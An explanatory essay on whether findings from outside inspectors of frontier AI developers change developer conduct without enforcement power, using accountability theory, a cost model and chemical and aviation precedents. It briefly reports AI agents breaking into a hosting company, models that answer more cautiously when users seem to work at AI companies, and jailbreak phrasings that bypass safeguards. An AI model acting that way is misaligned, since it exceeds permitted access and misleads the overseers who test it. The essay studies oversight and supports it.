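# Do Outside Inspection Findings Change What AI Developers Do When Inspectors Cannot Enforce Them?

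## What an outside inspection is and what inspectors can require

An outside inspection is any test, audit or review of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by people whom that company does not employ. Inspectors include government institutes, non-profit laboratories, consultancies, university researchers and reporters. They mainly inspect frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. An inspector who finds a fault can usually tell the developer, and often the public, but can seldom make the developer act on it. The evidence on whether developers change course anyway is hard to interpret without knowing how inspectors get access and what they may ask for.

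### Who does the inspecting

The UK government has run a testing body since November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the name change, lists four areas of work: misuse (chiefly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of the safeguards developers build in.

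Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed.

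Private evaluators do much of the remaining work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent non-profit in the field. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce, another non-profit, studies how models behave and how well developers test them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

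Other assessors have no private access. Academics test products that anyone can buy, rating groups grade companies on what they publish and promise, and journalists work from interviews and leaks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessment still relies on public information and public products. These assessors don't need a contract with the developer, but they can't see the model before release, and they can rarely learn from public material how the developer ran its own tests or whether it softened a bad result.

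Some outsiders with private access do work other than checking the developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes assessors who review the developer's own tests, others who study the same question with different methods, and others who supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The last group's work is useful but closer to contracting than to inspection, and "external testing" in a company's report could refer to either.

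### One inspection from start to finish

SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model by agreement with the company before the model's public release in 2026. OpenAI offered five business days of access. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days before a public release.

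Judging by the AI Security Institute's description of its own work, four business days is about enough to run its lightest tier of testing but not to check the results properly. In that tier, a model answers large sets of questions and a second model grades the answers against rubrics written by experts. The runs take a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. A middle tier adds another week or two of manual work, including some red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The deepest tier can run for several weeks and can include trials of whether people with the model do better at a task than people without it. These figures date from before 2025, and tools may have become faster since.

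The developer, not the inspector, then decides how to respond to the results. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the company decides whether to release the model. The company might train the model to refuse certain requests, postpone the launch, or release the model as it stands and disclose the problem.

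Published findings usually appear in the developer's system card, a document describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card can give little detail about how an outside tester reached its results, so some evaluators publish their own reports in full. Outsiders know about the missing day because SecureBio disclosed its working conditions.

Inspections can also follow an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days there at first, and six in total after being invited back twice. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment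 they rated well below that of human researchers.

### Five powers

Inspectors have different degrees of power over developers. An inspector may be able to get access to an unreleased model, internal records or staff. It may also be able to publish its findings without the developer's consent, or require the developer to answer them publicly, even if the developer does nothing else. Some inspectors may be able to require a fix or stop a release.

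From here on, "enforcement power" means the legal authority to penalize or stop a developer, for example through a fine, a recall, a suspended licence or a ban from the market. An inspector's demand for a fix counts as enforcement only if the law backs it, and is otherwise a recommendation, however firmly worded.

| Inspector | Get access | Publish | Demand a reply | Demand a fix | Stop a release |
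|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | By arrangement with developers | Has published test results | No | No, gives feedback | No |
| CAISSI (US) | By voluntary agreement | Has stopped publishing | No | No | No |
| METR, in the Hugging Face inquiry | By invitation, six days on site | Published its findings | No | No | No |
| SecureBio, in the Astra test | By agreement, four business days | Published its working conditions | No | No | No |

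The three right-hand columns contain only refusals, and the two on the left give inspectors less than they appear to. Every entry under access depends on the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant private access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Associated Press adds that the companies can drop the evaluations altogether. A developer may therefore decline to invite back an evaluator that publishes damaging findings, even if the evaluator had the right to publish them.

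Permission to publish also has limits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed admitting embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to some of its records, models and staff. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, they would have the right to publish, but Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. It could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, still expects commercial and political motives to shape the redactions.

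Car safety has a fuller form of outside inspection. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, so a carmaker's bad result comes from the same body that writes its rules.

One reasonable argument against simply copying that arrangement is that a regulator that blocked releases based on current tests would sometimes block the wrong ones. The AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that results are hard to extend beyond the settings of the test. But this argument applies only to the last two powers. It doesn't justify giving an inspector four days instead of 20, or letting a developer leave a finding unanswered.

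### The position in December 2026

US oversight of frontier models rests largely on voluntary arrangements. CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reported in May, and older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Two firmer proposals in Congress are not law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate proposal for a federal power to block releases, and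 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found the House's FRONTIER Act, which covers audits and incident reporting, still under revision. Binding rules come from the European Union and from US states, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the states are moving ahead while Congress has passed no comprehensive statute. States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to a trade group cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a total that includes AI bills of every sort. Although the EU's AI Act is binding, it only recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators, according to NPR.

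### When a change counts as a response

An adverse finding is an inspection result that reports a fault or hazard in an identifiable system or company. "Chatbots are easy to fool" does not qualify, because no developer has to accept that it applies to its own system or company. A response is a specific change to a model, safeguard, access rule or release date that the developer makes because of a finding. Most of the difficulty is in attribution, which is the evidence that the developer made the change because of that finding and not for some other reason.

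If a university team reports that a certain phrasing gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a month later the phrasing no longer works, the report may not be the reason. The developer's own testers may have found the same flaw earlier and scheduled the repair before the team's email arrived. Or the developer may have replaced the model with a new version for unrelated reasons; Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. It's also possible that nothing changed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frontier models do not give the same output every time and can be surprisingly sensitive to small differences in wording, so one failed attempt is weak evidence of a fix.

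A developer may also fix a fault without announcing it, sometimes for the good reason that describing the old flaw helps people look for the next one. A count of announced fixes will miss these cases, but counting every later improvement instead would credit inspectors with work they did not cause.

A developer may also announce a change that alters little, such as blocking the exact phrasing in the report while a close variant still works. Retesting should catch this, but the result may depend on who does the retest. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be, and Krywko reports that the answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, so retests are still worth doing, but there is reason to worry about a fix that only the original inspector has confirmed.

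The causes of a whole company's decisions are even harder to trace. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted four embedded assessors, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The outside report on the Hugging Face break-in, published less than three months before, might have prompted the decision, but any of several other events might also have been enough. Anthropic had since made its own pledge, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. California sued OpenAI at about the same time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and OpenAI itself cited the White House accord. How much the decision changed is also disputed. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety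 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access fell well short of what Altman had promised.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a finding caused a change, though outsiders often have nothing else. The evidence is stronger if the developer names the finding when it announces the change, and stronger still if the inspector runs the original test and some near variants on dated versions of the model from before and after the change. The most convincing design would compare developers that received a finding with similar developers that did not, but this is hard to do with so few companies at the frontier.

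## The argument that a finding matters only if someone can act on it

Some critics of voluntary inspection think they can answer the question without comparisons of that kind. They are only partly right when they argue, from what it means to hold anyone to account, that a developer will ignore a finding if ignoring it has no consequences.

### Accountability and its consequences

The argument relies on a definition of accountability from the study of public administration. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, which must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, the person or body that can question the actor and judge the answer. The definition also requires that the actor "may face consequences". Publishing information doesn't meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to read it, ask questions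 about it or reach a judgement.

Some scholars thought that explaining and debating were enough for accountability. Bovens disagreed because, in his view, an actor who cannot be sanctioned is merely supplying information. But he required only that the forum be able to impose sanctions, even if it never did.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this definition to AI and concludes that without sanctions there is no accountability. In his view, companies submit to outside checks when the market or the law forces them to. For example, makers of networking equipment have their products tested for compatibility because nobody would buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that worked with only some devices. Kun judges that neither market nor legal pressure is strong enough to make AI companies submit reliably, though he doesn't measure either.

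Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, include the same idea in their definition of an audit: an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. They reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. They concluded that only some audits led to the outcomes auditors wanted, and that effects such as recalls, redesigns and bans were fairly uncommon.

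Put as numbered premises, the argument against inspection without enforcement power runs as follows.

1. A developer is accountable for a fault only if someone can make it face consequences for leaving the fault in place.
2. Fixing a serious fault costs money or time, and a developer won't pay that cost unless ignoring the fault would cost it more.
3. Outside inspectors can't fine a developer, recall its model or stop a release.
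4. Therefore developers will ignore inspectors' findings about serious faults.

A finding can matter even if the inspectors can't enforce it, because others may be able to impose consequences, as Bovens explicitly allows. Ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but can still be very effective at getting people redress. Many public audit offices expose waste and suggest remedies they can't enforce, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency. Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

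A weaker version of the argument still holds. If a fault is expensive to fix, a finding about it changes nothing unless someone who learns of it can make the developer worse off. That person could be a customer or a judge who has never tested a model.

The survey by Birhane and colleagues fits the weaker claim better than the original one. They found that academic audits had less impact than the work of journalists and civil society groups, who have no enforcement power either. In their account, an audit's goal, target, scope and communication can matter much more than who carried it out or when. The comparison probably overstates the journalists' impact, though, because the team chose its non-academic cases as examples and may have picked well-known successes.

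Their evidence on enforcement has a similar weakness. They compare the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, with NIST, which can't enforce its AI guidance. They report no NIST audit that had a specific impact. But NIST mainly writes guidance and runs accuracy tests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the power to fine.

### The developer's decision as a sum

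The weaker claim can take the form of a decision rule. A developer acts on a finding when

B + Σ(p × L) > C

Here B is the developer's own benefit from the fix, such as a better product or fewer abusive users. C is the cost of the fix, including any revenue lost to a delay. The sum runs over the parties through which a finding can hurt the developer, namely reporters, customers, insurers, regulators and courts. For each party, p is the chance that it learns of the finding and acts on it, and L is the loss the developer would then suffer.

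The sum should include only losses that the fix would avert. If customers have already left because of a published finding and the fix won't bring them back, their departure gives the developer no reason to make it. The routes don't have to be independent. A newspaper story may make customers more likely to leave, and the sum still holds as long as the p for customers includes that effect and no loss is counted twice.

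Suppose a tester privately reports a phrasing that gets around a model's safeguards. In this invented example, blocking the phrasing costs the developer $1 million and saves it $3 million in losses from abusive users, so the developer blocks it without outside pressure.

Now suppose other testers publish two more serious findings, and each creates the same pressure. Each has a 50% chance of leading to press coverage that costs the developer $40 million, which adds $20 million to the sum, and a 10% chance of causing large customers worth $300 million to leave, which adds $30 million. One fault calls for restricting access to a feature, and the other calls for delaying a release by three months.

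| Fix (all figures in $ million) | Cost (C) | Own benefit (B) | Press and customers | Regulator | B plus pressure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a phrasing | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Fix |
| Restrict a feature | 60 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 | Fix |
| Delay three months, no regulator | 300 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 90 | Refuse |
| Delay three months, with a regulator | 300 | 40 | 50 | 240 | 330 | Delay |

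The regulator in the last row has a 30% chance of imposing an $800 million loss, which adds an expected loss of $240 million. A court with a 10% chance of imposing a $2.4 billion judgment would add the same amount.

Findings can therefore have an effect even when inspectors can't enforce them. Nobody with legal authority is involved in the decision to restrict the feature, yet the developer wouldn't have restricted it for its own benefit, which is $40 million less than the cost. With the blocked phrasing, however, the tester supplied only knowledge, and the developer would have made the same repair if its own staff had found the flaw. A developer could thus make many small repairs even if inspectors had no leverage.

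The rule also implies that findings should have less effect as C grows. If the only outside pressure comes from the press and customers, the developer in the example will accept a delay that costs less than $90 million and refuse one that costs more. A fair test of this prediction would compare equally serious faults, since more serious faults tend both to cost more to fix and to attract more pressure. The record of Responsible Care, a chemical industry code that began without penalties for members who ignored it, bears on the prediction, as does a Belfer Center count of developers' public responses to adverse findings.

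Enforcement power can also be too weak to change a developer's decision. If the regulator in the example had a 25% chance of acting instead of 30%, the total would be $290 million and the developer would release on time, as it would with no regulator.

The law can also lower the cost of a delay by making all rivals wait, since much of that cost comes from rivals who release in the meantime. If the cost fell to $150 million, an 8% chance that the regulator would act would be enough.

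Besides paying C or accepting the losses, a developer can try to lower p by limiting what an inspector may publish or by attacking the inspector's methods. Birhane and colleagues warn that auditors without a contract are easy to ignore and are exposed to retaliation and attacks on their methods. Auditors with a contract, whom they call "internal" even if they work for another firm, often get access before release but risk censorship or a scope too narrow to be useful. By that definition, several testers who examine frontier models before release are internal auditors, however independent they are in other respects.

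The rule treats a company as a single, careful decision-maker, which no company is. Staff who want a fault fixed may fail to persuade the people who set the release date, and those people may misjudge how likely a lawsuit is. The rule also covers only what happens after a finding, but inspections may have some of their effect earlier. Kun quotes Bovens's observation that many actors expect a bad judgement and adjust their policies in advance. If a developer fixes a fault because it knows inspectors are coming, no count of responses to findings will include that fix.

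### Whether powerless evaluation does harm

In the argument so far, an inspector at worst has no effect. Some critics think that inspectors make things worse. Gabriel Alfour makes this case at length in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, which recommends giving less money and attention to METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. He advises ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligence, and suggests that donors fund it instead, so he has a stake in the answer.

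Apollo Research's published account of how its work will reduce risk relies on regulations that require outside audits and require action when the results are worrying. Alfour responds that no such regulations exist. He adds that, as far as he knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything, and he believes that none has led to a developer's model being blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment. He reports no systematic search, and he would not know if a developer had quietly changed a model after a private report.

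Alfour mainly objects that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side by accepting that a company may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. He thinks that when experts warn of human extinction, the company should have to show that its research won't cause it.

This is the best part of his case, because the burden of proof determines who suffers from a poor inspection. At present, a short test, such as SecureBio's test of Astra, leaves the inspector with less evidence, and the developer can release the model anyway. If the developer had to prove safety, a short test would leave its proof incomplete, so the developer would have a reason to give inspectors more time.

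But nobody knows what would count as proof. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that also argues companies should carry the burden, says researchers have no concrete answer yet. One standard it suggests is a full or nearly full understanding of how a model makes its decisions. Requiring that today would amount to a ban on new frontier models. Alfour might accept a ban, but readers who want safer releases rather than a halt have less reason to agree with him.

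He also argues that evaluators serve as publicity for developers. They test models for free, and some list the companies as partners on their websites. Insiders have told him that they can't criticise the companies in public without losing access to the models. He quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said that METR's work up to then had not provided meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal authority to alert anyone. Under the decision rule, such an agreement brings p close to zero on every outside route. METR's published report on the Hugging Face break-in shows that such terms aren't universal.

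Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, help explain how publicity could make an inspector's work do more harm than good. Evaluation results serve at once as marketing, a governance tool and evidence for or against regulation. People in policy debates often talk about them as if they were technical standards, which experts agree on through a recognised body, even though AI companies play a large part in designing the evaluations. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this shifts authority from regulation to evaluation, and from specialists in fields such as consumer protection and civil rights to AI specialists.

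In the invented example, suppose that reassuring test results reduced the regulator's chance of acting from 30% to 20%. The pressure would fall by $80 million, and the developer would no longer delay.

These sources don't establish whether this has happened. Abdu and Jacobs study how people talk about evaluations, and much of their material concerns companies' own tests and benchmarks, which are very different from an outsider's adverse finding. Alfour says that evaluation diverts effort from campaigning for laws, but he doesn't identify a law that failed for this reason. He would rather inform lawmakers directly. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he says that most of them have never heard of the extinction risk.

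Readers who replied beneath Alfour's essay defended evaluators on the grounds that a later law could use their work. A law that constrains developers needs people who can check compliance, and if those people already have working tests, legislators need only make a voluntary arrangement compulsory. One reader called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because it's hard to pass a law before anyone has worked out the technical details, and creating a broad agency to work them out later takes more political will. Another pointed out that the United States shifted the burden of proof onto drug makers in stages, after weaker laws had made the change easier and a disaster had caused a public outcry. The same reader listed AI laws in the European Union, California and New York that Alfour had left out, and believed that evaluators had helped to get such laws passed, but gave no evidence.

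The defence is plausible, and it answers the claim that evaluation is worthless without regulation. But its value depends on a suitable law being passed. Until then, it is a reason to build tests and train testers, but not to expect developers to act on today's results. It also doesn't remove the worry about access. Evaluators who spend years working on the developers' terms may come to prefer tests that developers are comfortable with, and may make strong regulation less likely. One of the same readers raised that possibility and noted that Alfour hadn't shown it.

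### The threat of a law

A law can influence a company before anyone has passed it. Economists worked out how for pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a regulator who offers a polluter a deal: reduce emissions by an agreed amount now and avoid legislation. If the two sides fail to agree, the legislature imposes its own requirement with probability p. A company that cares only about its expected costs accepts the deal when

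cost of the voluntary reduction ≤ p × cost of the legal requirement

A company facing a 30% chance of a law that would cost it $1 billion would spend up to $300 million to avoid the risk, even if nobody has punished it yet. How much it does depends on how strong the threat is and which side bargains better. If the threat is weak and the company bargains well, the public gets a smaller reduction than the law would have required.

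Companies can also take voluntary steps to discourage people from campaigning for a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this and tested it on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. Companies cut emissions more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the study used as a measure of the threat of regulation. The measure is imperfect, since places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution.

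The pressure that a single finding puts on an AI developer depends on how much it changes the chance of a law. If a finding raised that chance from 30% to 35%, and the law would cost the developer $1 billion, the finding would add $50 million to the expected gain from fixing the fault, provided that the fix would bring the chance back down. A developer that thinks a law is certain to pass, or has no chance of passing, gains nothing in this way from fixing the fault. Developers may also be tempted to leave repairs to their rivals, because one developer's repair makes a law less likely for all of them. There are so few frontier developers that they may find it easier to share the burden than thousands of polluters would.

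The threat of legislation in the United States is real but hard to estimate. Congress may yet pass the proposals before it, but the White House accord might make legislation seem less urgent. A developer might therefore sign a voluntary accord because it fears a law, and signing could also make that law less likely.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite describe how a regulator can combine persuasion with force. The regulator starts by trying to persuade the company. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then moves to civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It returns to milder steps when the company cooperates. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base, where the regulator only persuades.

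Persuasion works there partly because the company knows the regulator can move to harsher measures. A regulator that seldom imposes fines may still make threats that companies believe, so the number of fines is a poor guide to how much fines matter. Kun gives a much older example with the same structure. Under Magna Carta, four barons would take a complaint to the king and ask him to put it right, and a body of 25 had the right to use force if he did not.

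Penalties in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as those at the top. A regulator whose only penalty is a ban will hesitate to use it, and companies know this. Under the decision rule, a 1% chance of a ban that costs $5 billion adds $50 million of pressure, while a 40% chance of a $500 million fine adds $200 million. A power to block releases, such as the one in the Senate proposal, might therefore influence developers less than modest fines that a regulator was willing to impose.

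Most inspectors of frontier models can try to persuade developers but cannot penalize them. They can pass findings to regulators, courts or large customers that have more power over developers, much as an audit office relies on parliament. But the recipient may not understand the finding or may have more urgent business, and either makes it less likely that the developer will face consequences.

Legislators could more easily add a duty to reply, which would require a developer to answer a finding publicly but not to do what it recommends. According to Kun, the political scientist Lindberg thinks the only sanction that belongs to accountability is a penalty for failing to answer properly. Answering is a much smaller burden on a developer than delaying a release, so even a small penalty for silence should usually be enough to get an answer. It is less certain that the duty would get the fault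 fixed, because a developer could answer that it has decided to change nothing. That answer would still put on record that the developer knew of the fault, and customers and courts could act on that.

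## Inspections with and without penalties in other industries

Other industries have had similar arrangements for decades. US chemical companies adopted a safety code in 1989 that carried no fines and required no outside checks, and it seems to have achieved little. The US agency that investigates transport accidents has issued recommendations since 1967 that it can't enforce, and recipients have adopted most of them. Neither result comes from an experiment, and the two settings differ in much more than their penalties.

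### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices, after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one could damage them all. The association made every member adopt the code but let members set their own targets. The section on pollution called for continuing reductions but did not specify how large.

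Each member graded its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code. Instead, it took what one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach, relying on meetings where companies that lagged behind might feel embarrassed in front of their peers.

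King and Lenox tested the code with emissions data that US factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not their owners belong to the association. The sample contained 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies and ran from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit. They then calculated

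relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

so that a large plant would not look dirty merely because it was large.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. From 1990, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox used a method that controls for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method relies only on data from the few companies that joined or left (membership rose from 130 to 160), so it could easily miss an effect. The results provide no evidence that the code reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it made pollution worse.

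The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after 1990 than before. But non-members accounted for the acceleration, while members improved no faster than they had before the code. Without a comparison to non-members, the code would have looked like a success. If an AI developer's models become safer after an inspection, it is similarly easy to credit the inspection by mistake.

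Companies chose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. If the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, their slow progress may reflect that difficulty and not the code. If they were already planning to cut pollution, the comparison makes the code look more effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using conditions at a company's other plants, which made the company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would put its Louisiana plant under the code. The pressure in New Jersey would have no other effect on pollution in Louisiana.

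An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants under the code did not reduce pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside it, and by several estimates their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher. Using a larger sample, the same two economists later estimated that the code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

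The method fails if cleaner technology spreads between a company's plants. If Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the pressure in New Jersey would have affected Louisiana directly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this problem, but they can't rule it out. Another weakness is that plants report their own emissions. King and Lenox suggest that members may have reported more fully than non-members and so looked dirtier than they were.

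A code could increase pollution if membership protects companies from criticism. King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member could cite the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could not easily tell careful members from careless ones. Under the decision rule, joining lowered the chance that anyone would hold a polluter accountable. A voluntary AI accord could protect its signatories in the same way if outsiders can't see which ones comply.

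This evidence is more relevant to voluntary promises than to inspections. Until 2002, Responsible Care had neither penalties nor outside certification, so its members had no outside findings to respond to. It might have worked better with inspectors, even ones without the power to punish. The results are consistent with the prediction that companies avoid expensive changes when nobody presses them, but neither study separates cheap reductions from expensive ones.

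The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry association that inspects its members, did have a regulator it could turn to. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its assessments of members to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied both the nuclear and chemical industries, judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, which may have made cooperation easier. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete fiercely.

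### Recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board

The strongest evidence for inspection without enforcement power comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It then sends recommendations to regulators, companies and others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, the board cannot require anyone to adopt a recommendation, but about 82% have historically led to improvements that the board judged acceptable. The annual rates in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008.

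Those rates never moved by more than 0.4 percentage points from one year to the next, which suggests that each is cumulative since 1967 rather than the result for a single year. If so, a bad decade would barely change them. The board also decides what counts as acceptable, and sometimes accepts a different change from the one it requested.

*Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) shows more clearly what happens to a recommendation. It followed a smaller sample, all 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. Their status as of January 2025 was as follows:

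| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Closed after acceptable action | 80 |
| Closed after unacceptable action | 29 |
| Closed because the board reconsidered or the recipient no longer existed | 9 |
| Open, with an acceptable response so far | 55 |
| Open, with an unacceptable response so far | 14 |

After five to ten years, recipients had completed acceptable action on 45% of the recommendations, excluding the nine that the board reconsidered or that no longer applied. That share will rise to 76% if recipients also complete acceptable action on all 55 recommendations with an acceptable response so far. These figures cover only aviation, so they don't contradict the 82% for all transport, but they show that much of the board's success takes years. The median closed recommendation took 1,463 days, or about four years, to close.

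More recent totals look better partly because they leave out open recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable in 2025, a success rate of 88%. A recommendation that a recipient has resisted for ten years doesn't lower the rate until the board closes it.

Even a perfect acceptance rate would not prove that the board caused the changes. Roggow found four recommendations that the board reconsidered, typically because the recipient had dealt with the risk in the weeks before the board formally issued the recommendation. Other recipients may have been planning changes that the board later counted as successes.

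### Why recipients usually agree

The board makes most of its aviation recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules for US aviation. The FAA received 131 of the 187 recommendations in Roggow's sample, and only 22 went solely to manufacturers or operators. The pattern is older than that sample. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues counted 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000, of which 1,396 went to the FAA.

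If the FAA agrees with the board, it can compel airlines and manufacturers to act. In 2018 the board urgently recommended a ban on commercial open-door flights where passengers wore harnesses they could not release quickly. The FAA issued the ban three days later. The companies that ran such flights then had to obey the FAA, although the finding came from the board, which has no enforcement power. The aviation record is therefore much stronger evidence that an inspector can persuade a regulator than that it can persuade a company.

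Congress can also turn a recommendation into an order. In July 2015 the board recommended that all newly built helicopters have crash-resistant fuel systems, including those based on older designs. The following year, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to evaluate its standards and update them as necessary. The Congressional Research Service also credits the board with helping build support for the law that made many railroads install automatic systems to prevent collisions.

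Some recipients of safety recommendations must respond to them, even if they refuse to adopt them. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to tell the National Transportation Safety Board in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The response must include a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also send Congress an annual report that explains refusals and missed deadlines. The U.S. Code's *Responses to safety recommendations* sets the same 90-day limit for the head of the Coast Guard. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the department's limit to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires regular updates on those still open.

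The transport statute requires the Secretary to reply to the board, but not manufacturers or airlines. Roggow found that some trade and professional associations never replied. This shows that even a well-known public body with an accident report can get no reply, though a few silent associations don't prove that the legal duty makes officials answer.

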